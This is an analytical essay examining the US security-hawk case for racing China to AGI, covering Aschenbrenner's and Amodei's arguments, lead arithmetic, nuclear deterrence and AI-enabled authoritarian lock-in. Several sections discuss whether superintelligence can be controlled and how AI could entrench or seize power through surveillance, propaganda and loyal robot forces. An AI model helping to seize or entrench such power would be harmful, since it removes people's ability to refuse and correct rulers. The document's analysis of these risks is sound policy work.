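# The case from US security hawks that racing to AGI is necessary

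## The argument and the people who make it

Supporters of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) argue on national security grounds that the United States and its allies must build it before China does, because an authoritarian state that got there first could dominate everyone else. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human experts in every field. Since 2024, officials, legislators, commentators and AI executives have all made versions of the argument for racing. "Security hawk" here means anyone who argues on national security grounds that the US must reach AGI first or keep a lead over China. The label is loose, and some of the people it covers disagree sharply with one another.

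Compute is the computing power, mainly advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) governs the People's Republic of China (PRC). Hawks often name the Party as the rival to distinguish the regime from the Chinese people.

American worry about an AI race with China is older than the argument about AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, begins in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and the belief then spread among officials in Washington that AGI was imminent,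 that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

### The premises

Advocates rarely set the argument out step by step. Assembled from their writings and speeches, it runs roughly like this:

1. AGI is near.
2. Whoever leads in AGI gains a decisive advantage, meaning a margin of power so large that rivals can no longer resist or catch up.
3. An authoritarian state with that advantage would use it to dominate others.
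4. China will compete for the lead, or at least may, and it has the means to.
5. Neither side can rely on the other to hold back.
6. The winner can control what it builds.

Therefore the US and its allies must be first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made nearly all of this argument in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He argued that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the Gulf War, and that a dictator with superintelligence could remove every historical threat to his rule. He argued that China would make an extraordinary effort once the CCP "wakes up to AGI", though he did not claim it was already racing. He thought it could catch up by building more power plants and data centres than the US and by stealing American research. He called the hope for a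 safety treaty "fanciful".

The claim that AGI is near looks more plausible now than it did in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" then that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that his view was a minority one in the industry, as most experts did not think that AGI would grow out of the language models of the day. Two years later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that another year or two of the existing trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". By September he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI. This is called recursive self-improvement,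 and its extreme form is called an intelligence explosion.

Without the premise about control, the argument doesn't show that an American victory would be good. The other five premises explain only why a Chinese victory would be bad for everyone else, and if nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters much less who switches it on. Hawks recognize this problem. Aschenbrenner expects "extreme safety risks" during an intelligence explosion and wants a lead partly so that the US can slow down in the middle of one. But the premise gets harder to defend as the claims about AI's power get stronger. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, a critic of the race narrative, asks why, if AI becomes strong enough to outweigh industry, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country powerful, we should assume that the United States will still control it.

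### Three things "must be first" can mean

People who accept the argument often run together three conclusions:

- develop AI as fast as possible;
- keep a lead of a given length, where the lead is the time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has today;
- slow the rival down.

A person can want all three, but a policy can serve one and work against another. In September, for example, Amodei proposed that AI companies improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. He would start by giving outside evaluators employee-like access to the companies, then have companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and then seek whatever coordination with authoritarian governments proves possible. This gives up maximum speed, but Amodei maintains that the United States would not lose its lead if the slowdown were coordinated.

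Whether he is right depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose American labs are seven months ahead. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, said this was the usual estimate until recently. If pacing delays American labs by four months and doesn't delay Chinese labs, three months of lead remain. To keep all seven, the US has to slow the Chinese labs by four months too. Elliot Leavy attacked the proposal in an article headlined *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). That description is fair if the aim is to go as fast as possible, or if nothing else holds China back, but not if the aim is a lead of a certain length and other measures can make up the lost months.

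Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) sets a goal of a 12 to 24 month lead in frontier capabilities. Aschenbrenner's figure for a "healthy lead" is about two years. Both are well above the current gap, which Anthropic puts at "at least several months". Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives a similar estimate. "Keeping" the lead therefore means making it much longer. Anthropic's plan would do this mostly by slowing Chinese labs. The company wants the government to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese labs' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and deter distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It also wants democracies to adopt AI faster, but that would do little by itself to widen the gap between the best models.

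Bauschard complains that the hawks do not specify which capabilities the US should lead in, by how much, or for how long. Anthropic's paper is more specific than most. It divides the competition into four fronts: how capable the models are, how widely a country's own firms and agencies use them, whose AI the rest of the world runs on, and whether a country stays politically stable through the economic change. Anthropic ranks capability first but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. It expects an ongoing contest for advantage, and objects to the word "race" for wrongly suggesting a finish line after which one side has won for good.

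I would not treat that as a quibble over words.

Aschenbrenner thinks a couple of years' lead on superintelligence would mean complete dominance. On that view, the race has an end and the US has to win it. If Anthropic is right that the contest goes on, a country has to keep renewing its lead, and it might recover from reaching AGI a few months late.

### The advocates

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He asks more of the state than anyone else discussed here. He wants the labs tightly secured against Chinese espionage and expects superintelligence to become a national defence project. Once it is clear that the US will win, he would have it end the race by offering China a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

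Amodei's best-known contribution is the "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use a lead in AI to set terms for other countries. He relies more on export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad, and is less dismissive of talks with China. Anthropic supports safety discussions with Chinese experts now, though it thinks they will go best when the US is far ahead. Since September 2026, Amodei has also been the clearest example of a hawk who wants a lead in AI without rapid development.

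The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is the official body most closely tied to the goal of reaching AGI first. Congress created it in October 2000 to report every year on what trade with China means for national security (USCC's *China Bulletin*, 2026). Its 2024 report called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and two of its members discuss the idea in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Anna Tong of Reuters noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the bipartisan commission gave no specific investment strategy. Its later work has a wider focus. The 2025 report treated quantum computing and AI together as sources of lasting advantage, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). A staff paper, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), warned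 that even if limits on China's training compute succeed, China might still build an AI advantage in manufacturing, where factories that use AI generate data for improving it.

Members of Congress tend to talk about "AI" rather than AGI. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, told a hearing in June 2026 that the leading nation in AI would set the terms of the world economy and hold the military high ground (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Two weeks later he called the competition "a moral race". At the same event Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared AI to the spider that gave Spider-Man his powers, with America as the superhero and China as the supervillain (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). This version of the case is vaguer than Aschenbrenner's but sturdier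 in one respect, because the claim that better AI makes for a stronger military does not depend on AGI arriving soon, or at all.

The Trump administration is the hardest to place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that the biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further, saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). A Pentagon memo of January 2026 refers in passing to "the AI arms race", and Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that the memo assumes the race without arguing for it.

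Yet other people around Trump have rejected the first premise. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI would arrive soon a harmful distraction that events had all but disproved. The acceleration of 2026 has made that judgement hard to defend. David Sacks, formerly the White House AI czar, took winning to mean that the world would run on American technology. Transformer argues that without AGI as the finish line, there is less reason to cut off China's supply of chips, and exporting American hardware starts to look like the way to win. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Anthropic also wants the US to win, but it asks for chip exports to China to be restricted.

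Defence companies have a more immediate concern. Chris Brose, a former government official, is an executive at Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in April 2026, Brose argued that China gets results by making its defence developers compete ruthlessly and then giving the winner the state's full backing, while the Pentagon plans like a communist bureaucracy. He proposes buying cheap autonomous systems in large numbers, soon enough to deter a war over Taiwan. His argument is about racing China in military technology and does not depend on any of the claims about superintelligence.

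Several of these advocates stand to gain if Washington believes them. Aschenbrenner runs a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. Anduril is building a robotic fighter jet for the US Air Force. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the market and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed pacing it. Tighter export controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia, by contrast, makes money by selling chips abroad and calls the controls "misguided". A financial motive is a good reason to check the factual claims, especially those about what China is doing, though it doesn't make an argument wrong. According to a New Yorker report recounted by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions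 of dollars of public money to match it. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

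## Why being first is said to be decisive

A country that falls behind in one military technology can usually make up for it elsewhere. Aschenbrenner accepts this for stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles. He thinks superintelligence is different because it would speed up work on every other technology, so the country that had it would soon lead in all of them. His argument in *Situational Awareness* has four steps:

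1. AI takes over research. The leader soon has billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans, working day and night.
2. The leader sets them to work on weapons, and the military advances of a century take less than a decade.
3. AI solves robotics, which automates physical labour as well. The economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and robot factories could turn out millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.
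4. The leader becomes able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can fire them, so even a nuclear arsenal no longer protects a country that has fallen behind.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of only months might be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast enough. Even before anyone had built the robot factories, the first superintelligences could shut down older militaries by hacking them, or threaten every opposing leader with small drones. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow all this down, but argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require anything godlike.

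### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991 as evidence that a technological lead can be decisive. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, though attackers normally need three to five times the defender's numbers to dislodge a dug-in army. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, with advantages such as guided munitions, early stealth, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

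The 1991 Gulf War is good evidence that an army with a fairly ordinary lead in technology can destroy one that looks equal on paper. It is weaker evidence about what a lead in AI would do. The coalition's troops already had their better equipment and knew how to use it, and the coalition had bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground attack began. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition aimed to get Iraq out of Kuwait, which is much easier than making a rival submit permanently, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

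The comparison also depends on how many years of lead in weapons each year of lead in AI would produce. Aschenbrenner's figure of a century of progress in a decade implies ten. At that rate, a lead of two or three years on superintelligence would produce the 20 to 30 years that the coalition had over Iraq. A lead of seven months would produce about six years, which is a real advantage but a much smaller one. A lead that short would be decisive only through the shortcut, or if progress were much faster than ten years per year.

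### From better models to better armies

Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage, such as an American lab having the best model, would turn into military domination, and why the argument leaves out manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes sets out a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI arrives. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country has to apply it in ways that are worth the cost. A country could therefore lead in AGI and still lose ground if its rival put weaker systems to work sooner or more cheaply.

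Some of the delay is physical. An automated engineer might design a missile in an afternoon, but somebody still has to build the factory, obtain the materials and test the missile. Armed forces also take time to adapt. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues on the 80,000 Hours podcast that even if a breakthrough came overnight, they would still have to test it, rewrite their doctrine and change their bureaucracies. They rarely do this as fast as the technology advances, and they have good reason to be slow when a mistake could start a nuclear war.

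Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives a reason to think the industrial bottleneck is less severe than it looks. Much of the cost of military hardware comes from desk work. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, and administrative work such as finance, legal and compliance takes another 21% to 22%. Desk work also raises the price of parts. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, without any progress in robotics.

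The company accounts support only part of the tenfold saving Pimpale predicts. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, the remaining costs would still be 31% to 51% of the original total, making the hardware two to three times cheaper. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale argues that it could, because production includes a lot of test and quality engineering, and defence contractors pay extra for paperwork and security clearances. But this forecast for a whole industry rests on two firms' accounts and some plausible reasoning. The change would also take years, during which a rival may obtain similar AI.

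### Whether a follower can catch up

In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) takes a simpler case for being first from Chris Brose of Anduril. Brose thinks that because better AI helps to build the next AI, whoever is in front improves faster, and the country behind may have lost a lead that is "never recoverable". During the Cold War, by contrast, if the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could catch up by building them faster. Brose's argument for being first depends entirely on self-improving AI, unlike his case for cheap autonomous weapons.

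The 2024 arguments that AI would not be doing AI research any time soon fairly described the models of the time, but they have not held up as reasons to expect a long delay. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected to Aschenbrenner that language models could not reason, that good training data might run out, and that an AI doing research would soon be building on its own fabrications if it made things up even occasionally. He cited a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%.

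The most direct evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data from Anthropic and interviewing about 15 of its employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

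That estimate is less certain than it sounds. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes models from other labs. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic also redacted the majority of the evidence that the team found most informative, so outsiders can't reconstruct the reasoning.

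A second piece of evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki (2026) released in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the model goes through the later stages of training. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same material from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

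The steep drop may have an explanation other than AI self-improvement. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) offers one that fits the dates. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it fixed the problem, released a model that combined two years of ordinary human research, and then quickly scaled up with computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, only that any other explanation has to be better than this one to be accepted. If it is right, part of the drop comes from clearing a backlog, and the slope should flatten.

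Loss also misses part of what makes models better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their scores on a general measure of capability as 127 and 149. A country's position relative to its rivals could therefore change a good deal without any change in the loss curve.

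The evidence makes it likely that AI is already speeding up AI research, probably by about a factor of two at one leading lab, well below the tenfold speedup in Aschenbrenner's argument. The speedup may grow, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Brose's conclusion needs something more, though. It needs the follower to miss out on the acceleration. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its pace of research doubles. How far behind the follower is a year later depends on when its own pace doubles:

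| When the follower's pace doubles | Time it needs, a year later, to reach the leader's level |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 19 months |
| When it reaches the capability at which the leader's pace doubled | 7 months |
| At the same moment as the leader's | 3.5 months |

Brose's argument describes the first row, where the gap keeps growing. In the second row, the follower makes the same advances as the leader but stays seven months behind. This lead is now worth more, because seven months contain twice as much progress. The third row could happen if the follower does its research with the leader's models or copies of them. We can't tell from self-improvement alone which row we are in.

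The industrial expansion has the same structure. If two economies start at equal size and one grows at 30% a year thanks to AGI while the other grows at 3%, the first is about 10 times as large after ten years. If the second instead adopts AGI after two years and then also grows at 30%, the first stays about 1.6 times as large, because both now grow at the same rate. In general, the ratio settles at (1.30/1.03)^L, where L is the follower's delay in years. A delay of five years gives 3.2 to 1, and seven months gives 1.15 to 1.

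The ten-to-one result requires the leader to grow 30% a year, which would be astonishing, and the follower to fail to copy that growth for ten years. RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the US government, has a report on when an early lead in AGI becomes durable economic dominance and when it brings only temporary gains.

The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes for a long lead. The American monopoly lasted roughly four years, according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. That is longer than the lead Aschenbrenner thinks would mean complete dominance, yet the United States did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says this was because American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a preemptive nuclear strike, and did not want another war or the blame for starting one.

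A hawk can correctly reply that atomic bombs don't design better atomic bombs, which is why a lead of a few years might matter more with AI. But the Soviet Union caught up partly by spying, and an AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb factory. The leader in AI probably has to act to keep its lead, such as by withholding chips, guarding its models or using force. The follower might also attack the leader's data centres before the leader wins, a possibility that IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines.

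### Nuclear weapons

Even a ten-to-one advantage might not let one country dominate another. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic weight of North Korea. Winter-Levy uses both cases on the 80,000 Hours podcast to show that an economic advantage helps little against a nuclear-armed state on matters that state cares about enough. Its second-strike capability protects it, since enough of its weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker.

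He and Lalwani describe three ways AI might take that protection away. An attacker could find and destroy all of the other side's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the other side launched. They think each is harder than AI researchers tend to assume.

Submarines are the hardest to find. A searcher has to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and the boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. But the defender can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. A single boat that escapes could carry up to 200 warheads.

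The missile trucks that Russia and China use look more exposed, because AI is good at picking out vehicles from a mass of satellite images. But a country can counter this with simple measures that don't need good AI, such as hanging netting over its roads, building decoy trucks or driving the real ones faster. Edward Geist, a scholar at RAND, is more sceptical still. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he argues that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", improving deception rather than detection.

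Missile defence might have to stop hundreds of missiles, travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, in less than half an hour. Winter-Levy mentions talk of spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on an American system that might block North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Command-and-control networks are the most uncertain case, because outsiders can't tell how well they would withstand AI-assisted hacking. Even cutting them might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

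An attacker would have to do most of this at once, without having rehearsed it. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where every Chinese nuclear weapon was, and whether he would risk the country on it.

Pimpale replies that these obstacles have held because overcoming them was too expensive, and that AI could lower the cost. He imagines satellites and underwater drones that watch the whole ocean, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. If the interceptor costs $100,000, the defender has the advantage. A threatened country could build more silos and submarines, but it would spend more on each one than the leader would spend to neutralise it.

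This is a serious argument, and countermeasures don't fully answer it, because they cost money too. But in the example interceptors become a hundred times cheaper, while Pimpale forecasts a factor of ten. That would bring the cost of an interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. The leader could then win only by outspending its rival, which again depends on how long the rival's economy lags behind.

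Many academics think a first strike that destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons would be of little use, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. American policymakers have long put more value on limiting the damage, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. By that reasoning, AI could give a country leverage well before it made a perfect strike possible.

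Lalwani and Winter-Levy are least confident about a fast intelligence explosion. In that case, the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than the threatened country can adapt. Rivals would notice thousands of new sensors in the sea or interceptors in orbit, and would have years to respond. But they might not notice if American AI suddenly got much better at interpreting intelligence that the United States already collects. This is the most plausible way for a short lead to matter a great deal. It requires no industrial expansion, though it does require a leader willing to act on a secret, untested capability within a brief window.

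Winning a war also doesn't guarantee that a country gets its way. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban, and lost to both. Aschenbrenner could answer that neither war involved billions of drones or robot police, so the comparison may eventually stop holding. But then the claim about dominance depends on the most speculative parts of his argument.

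Goldstein and Salib (2025) pose a dilemma for the hawks in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if it doesn't survive, the danger is grave whoever wins. The first possibility is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, since a Chinese lead that could never subdue the United States might still be decisive against Taiwan. A hawk can accept the second and still want to race, provided they can show that the danger would be worse if China were ahead.

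## Why an authoritarian lead is feared most

Hawks think the danger would be worse with China ahead, mainly because AI could make a dictatorship less dependent on people who might disobey. Dictators need police, soldiers, officials and informers to watch the population and suppress protests, and these people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, for example, a hardline coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

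Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, describes this need for cooperation as a natural check on anyone trying to seize or entrench power illegitimately. Advanced AI could remove the check by doing the work of the people who might have refused.

### How AI could make a dictatorship permanent

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* gives the most extreme version. It describes a dictatorship in which millions of robots police the streets and AI systems loyal to the dictator assess every citizen for dissent, helped by near-perfect lie detection. The army is made up of robots that obey a single leader, so it can't mount a coup or side with a rebellion. Every past dictatorship was temporary, but this one might be permanent. The result would be lock-in, a political order that nobody can overturn from inside or outside.

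Anthropic made a more cautious claim in May 2026. It argued that the need for human enforcers has always limited the reach of authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove that need. It warned that AI could cement authoritarian rule, but did not predict that such rule would last forever.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) adds two tools that don't involve force. An AI companion that knew its users for years could gradually shape all their opinions, so that they accepted a level of repression they would otherwise rebel against. AI could also act as a "virtual Bismarck", giving a ruler strategic advice.

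Surveillance shows why the number of enforcers matters. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is organising resistance in a country of a billion people, and that a monitoring system classifies 99% of people correctly. It would flag 99,000 of the 100,000 organisers, along with about 10 million innocent people. Human police could not investigate that many cases properly, but an AI that could read each suspect's messages and question them at length might. A regime would benefit even if AI replaced only some of its enforcers. A regime that needs two million enforcers has to take many people whose loyalty is doubtful, but one that needs only twenty thousand can choose fanatics and pay them well.

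Dictatorships can end through coups and revolts, but also when rulers die without an agreed successor, or when their states lose wars or fall behind rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes ways AI might prevent some of these endings. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with new copies, so that its loyalty never drifted. It could also use AI to make an irrevocable commitment to retaliate against an attack, which would discourage outsiders from intervening. But a saved copy would solve the succession problem only if someone had specified whom it should obey after the leader died. Competition from other states would also remain unless one government ruled the world.

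*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. People obey partly because they have feelings and fear punishment. A machine has no feelings or fear, so its loyalty may be worth very little once it starts behaving unpredictably. Automation also leaves the regime with many redundant and disaffected citizens.

The point about machine loyalty is a good one, and it creates a problem for the hawks, because a permanent dictatorship requires the dictator to have worked out how to control advanced AI. The point about disaffected citizens is weaker, because people with no jobs can't go on strike and would face an army that never refuses an order.

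### The evidence from Xinjiang

The hawks' main evidence comes from Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live. Anthropic points out that state security agencies there have systematically used facial recognition, collected biometric data and monitored communications, and argues that humans alone could not have achieved repression on this scale. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes one of the systems, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which reportedly links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and continuously checks their behaviour for supposed signs of social instability. The authorities sometimes act on uncertain probabilities. A separate programme, Sharp Eyes, combines surveillance cameras, number-plate readers and mapping tools.

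The CCP has used the tools available to it, which is strong evidence that it would use better ones if it had them. It is weaker evidence that AI can replace human enforcers. Aschenbrenner notes that China put a million Uyghurs in camps and recruits citizens to report on their neighbours, and both take a lot of people. So far AI has made human enforcers more productive, but no government has yet managed to do without them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) similarly concludes that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance but is not the origin of authoritarian practices.

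### Rule at home and rule abroad

Even if AI would let the CCP lock in its rule over China, that wouldn't by itself mean the United States has to race. To control its population, a government needs better AI than the population has, and it can have that while being years behind the United States. If the US reaches AGI two years before China, on this argument permanent dictatorship in China arrives two years later than it otherwise would.

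Amodei writes that even if no country could overpower the others, the world might split into autocratic spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each repressing people who have no powerful AI of their own. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. Supporters of racing must therefore also argue either that the regime would impose its rule on other countries or that the United States would use its lead to help people already living under it.

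*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a hostile reply to Amodei in Current Affairs, disputes the claim that a state's authoritarianism makes it a threat to other countries. It argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic, and that the relevant question is whether a state is aggressive beyond its borders. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression, but the article argues that this is no reason to consider China a threat to the United States.

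Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the CCP's intentions and that the party might leave other countries alone. But he points to its crushing of freedom in Hong Kong, its aim of taking Taiwan, its wish for a China-centred world order, and its practice of hauling families into police stations when a child overseas attends a protest. Anthropic adds that China's exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. This is cause for concern, above all in Taiwan, but it does not come close to showing that the CCP plans to rule the world.

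A hawk can answer that a state's behaviour while others can deter it is weak evidence of what it would do once they couldn't. Amodei suggests that AI surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, without an invasion or any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense.

The magazine's distinction also leaves out that, while aggressiveness affects whether a state tries to dominate others, the way it governs affects what happens to them if it succeeds. If China gained control of Taiwan, the Taiwanese would have good reason to care how it treats dissidents at home.

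The alternative is to race out of concern for people already under authoritarian rule, and the two leading hawks differ on this. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference might reassure Beijing, but it would not help the Uyghurs. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to contain autocracies and limit their "AI totalitarian abuses", with democratic intelligence services using AI to "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from the inside. He also hopes for an international taboo under which some uses of powerful AI, such as large-scale surveillance, would count as crimes against humanity. Amodei's approach takes the victims more seriously, but it also gives the CCP more reason to fear losing, because the coalition's lead would threaten its hold on power at home.

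### The argument from pluralism

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". He does not claim that democracy must win because Western values are correct, and he quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "time has upset many fighting faiths".

The argument starts from the premise that every society is probably wrong about something important, as past societies were. People discover such mistakes by criticising the authorities, trying different ways of living, and competing. Lock-in would end that process, so the rulers' errors at the time could last indefinitely. A free society may have worse values than a dictatorship on some question, but its people can still correct them.

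This is a better argument than an appeal to Western values, since people who reject those values can still accept it. But it also counts against lock-in by anyone else, including Americans with admirable intentions. Aschenbrenner accepts this, since he thinks anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it to crush dissent. He hopes the United States would follow the wisdom of the men who wrote its constitution.

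It is also hard to reconcile with the victory he wants, in which the United States gains complete dominance and enforces safety norms on the rest of the world. That might leave other countries free to choose their own values, but no rival could correct the United States if it went wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the related point that without competition from other states, the constitution of a global government might last an extremely long time. On pluralist grounds, then, an American lead is good only if the US refrains from using much of the power it brings.

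### The same tools in a democracy

Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second on his list of threats, below the CCP but above AI companies such as his own and other non-democratic countries with large data centres. Democracies normally have safeguards against their armed forces and intelligence agencies turning on the population. In the US these include the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military for law enforcement. But AI tools need so few operators that a government might use them to get around these safeguards and the norms behind them. He adds that some democracies are already letting the safeguards erode.

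His rule is that a democracy should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make it more like its autocratic adversaries. He proposes several limits:

- **Surveillance and propaganda.** Mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda should be off limits entirely.
- **New law.** Recording every conversation in public places would probably be constitutional in the US. It used to be pointless because nobody could listen to it all, but AI could turn the recordings into a picture of most citizens' loyalties. Amodei would support civil liberties legislation to prevent this, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.
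- **Autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice.** Democracies need these for defence, so he would allow them under close scrutiny. His main fear is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee them.
- **AI companies.** They might publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

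A month after Amodei published the essay, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, insisted that AI companies permit any lawful use of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026), Amodei refused to drop two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly that current AI is too unreliable to run them. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied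 to an American company.

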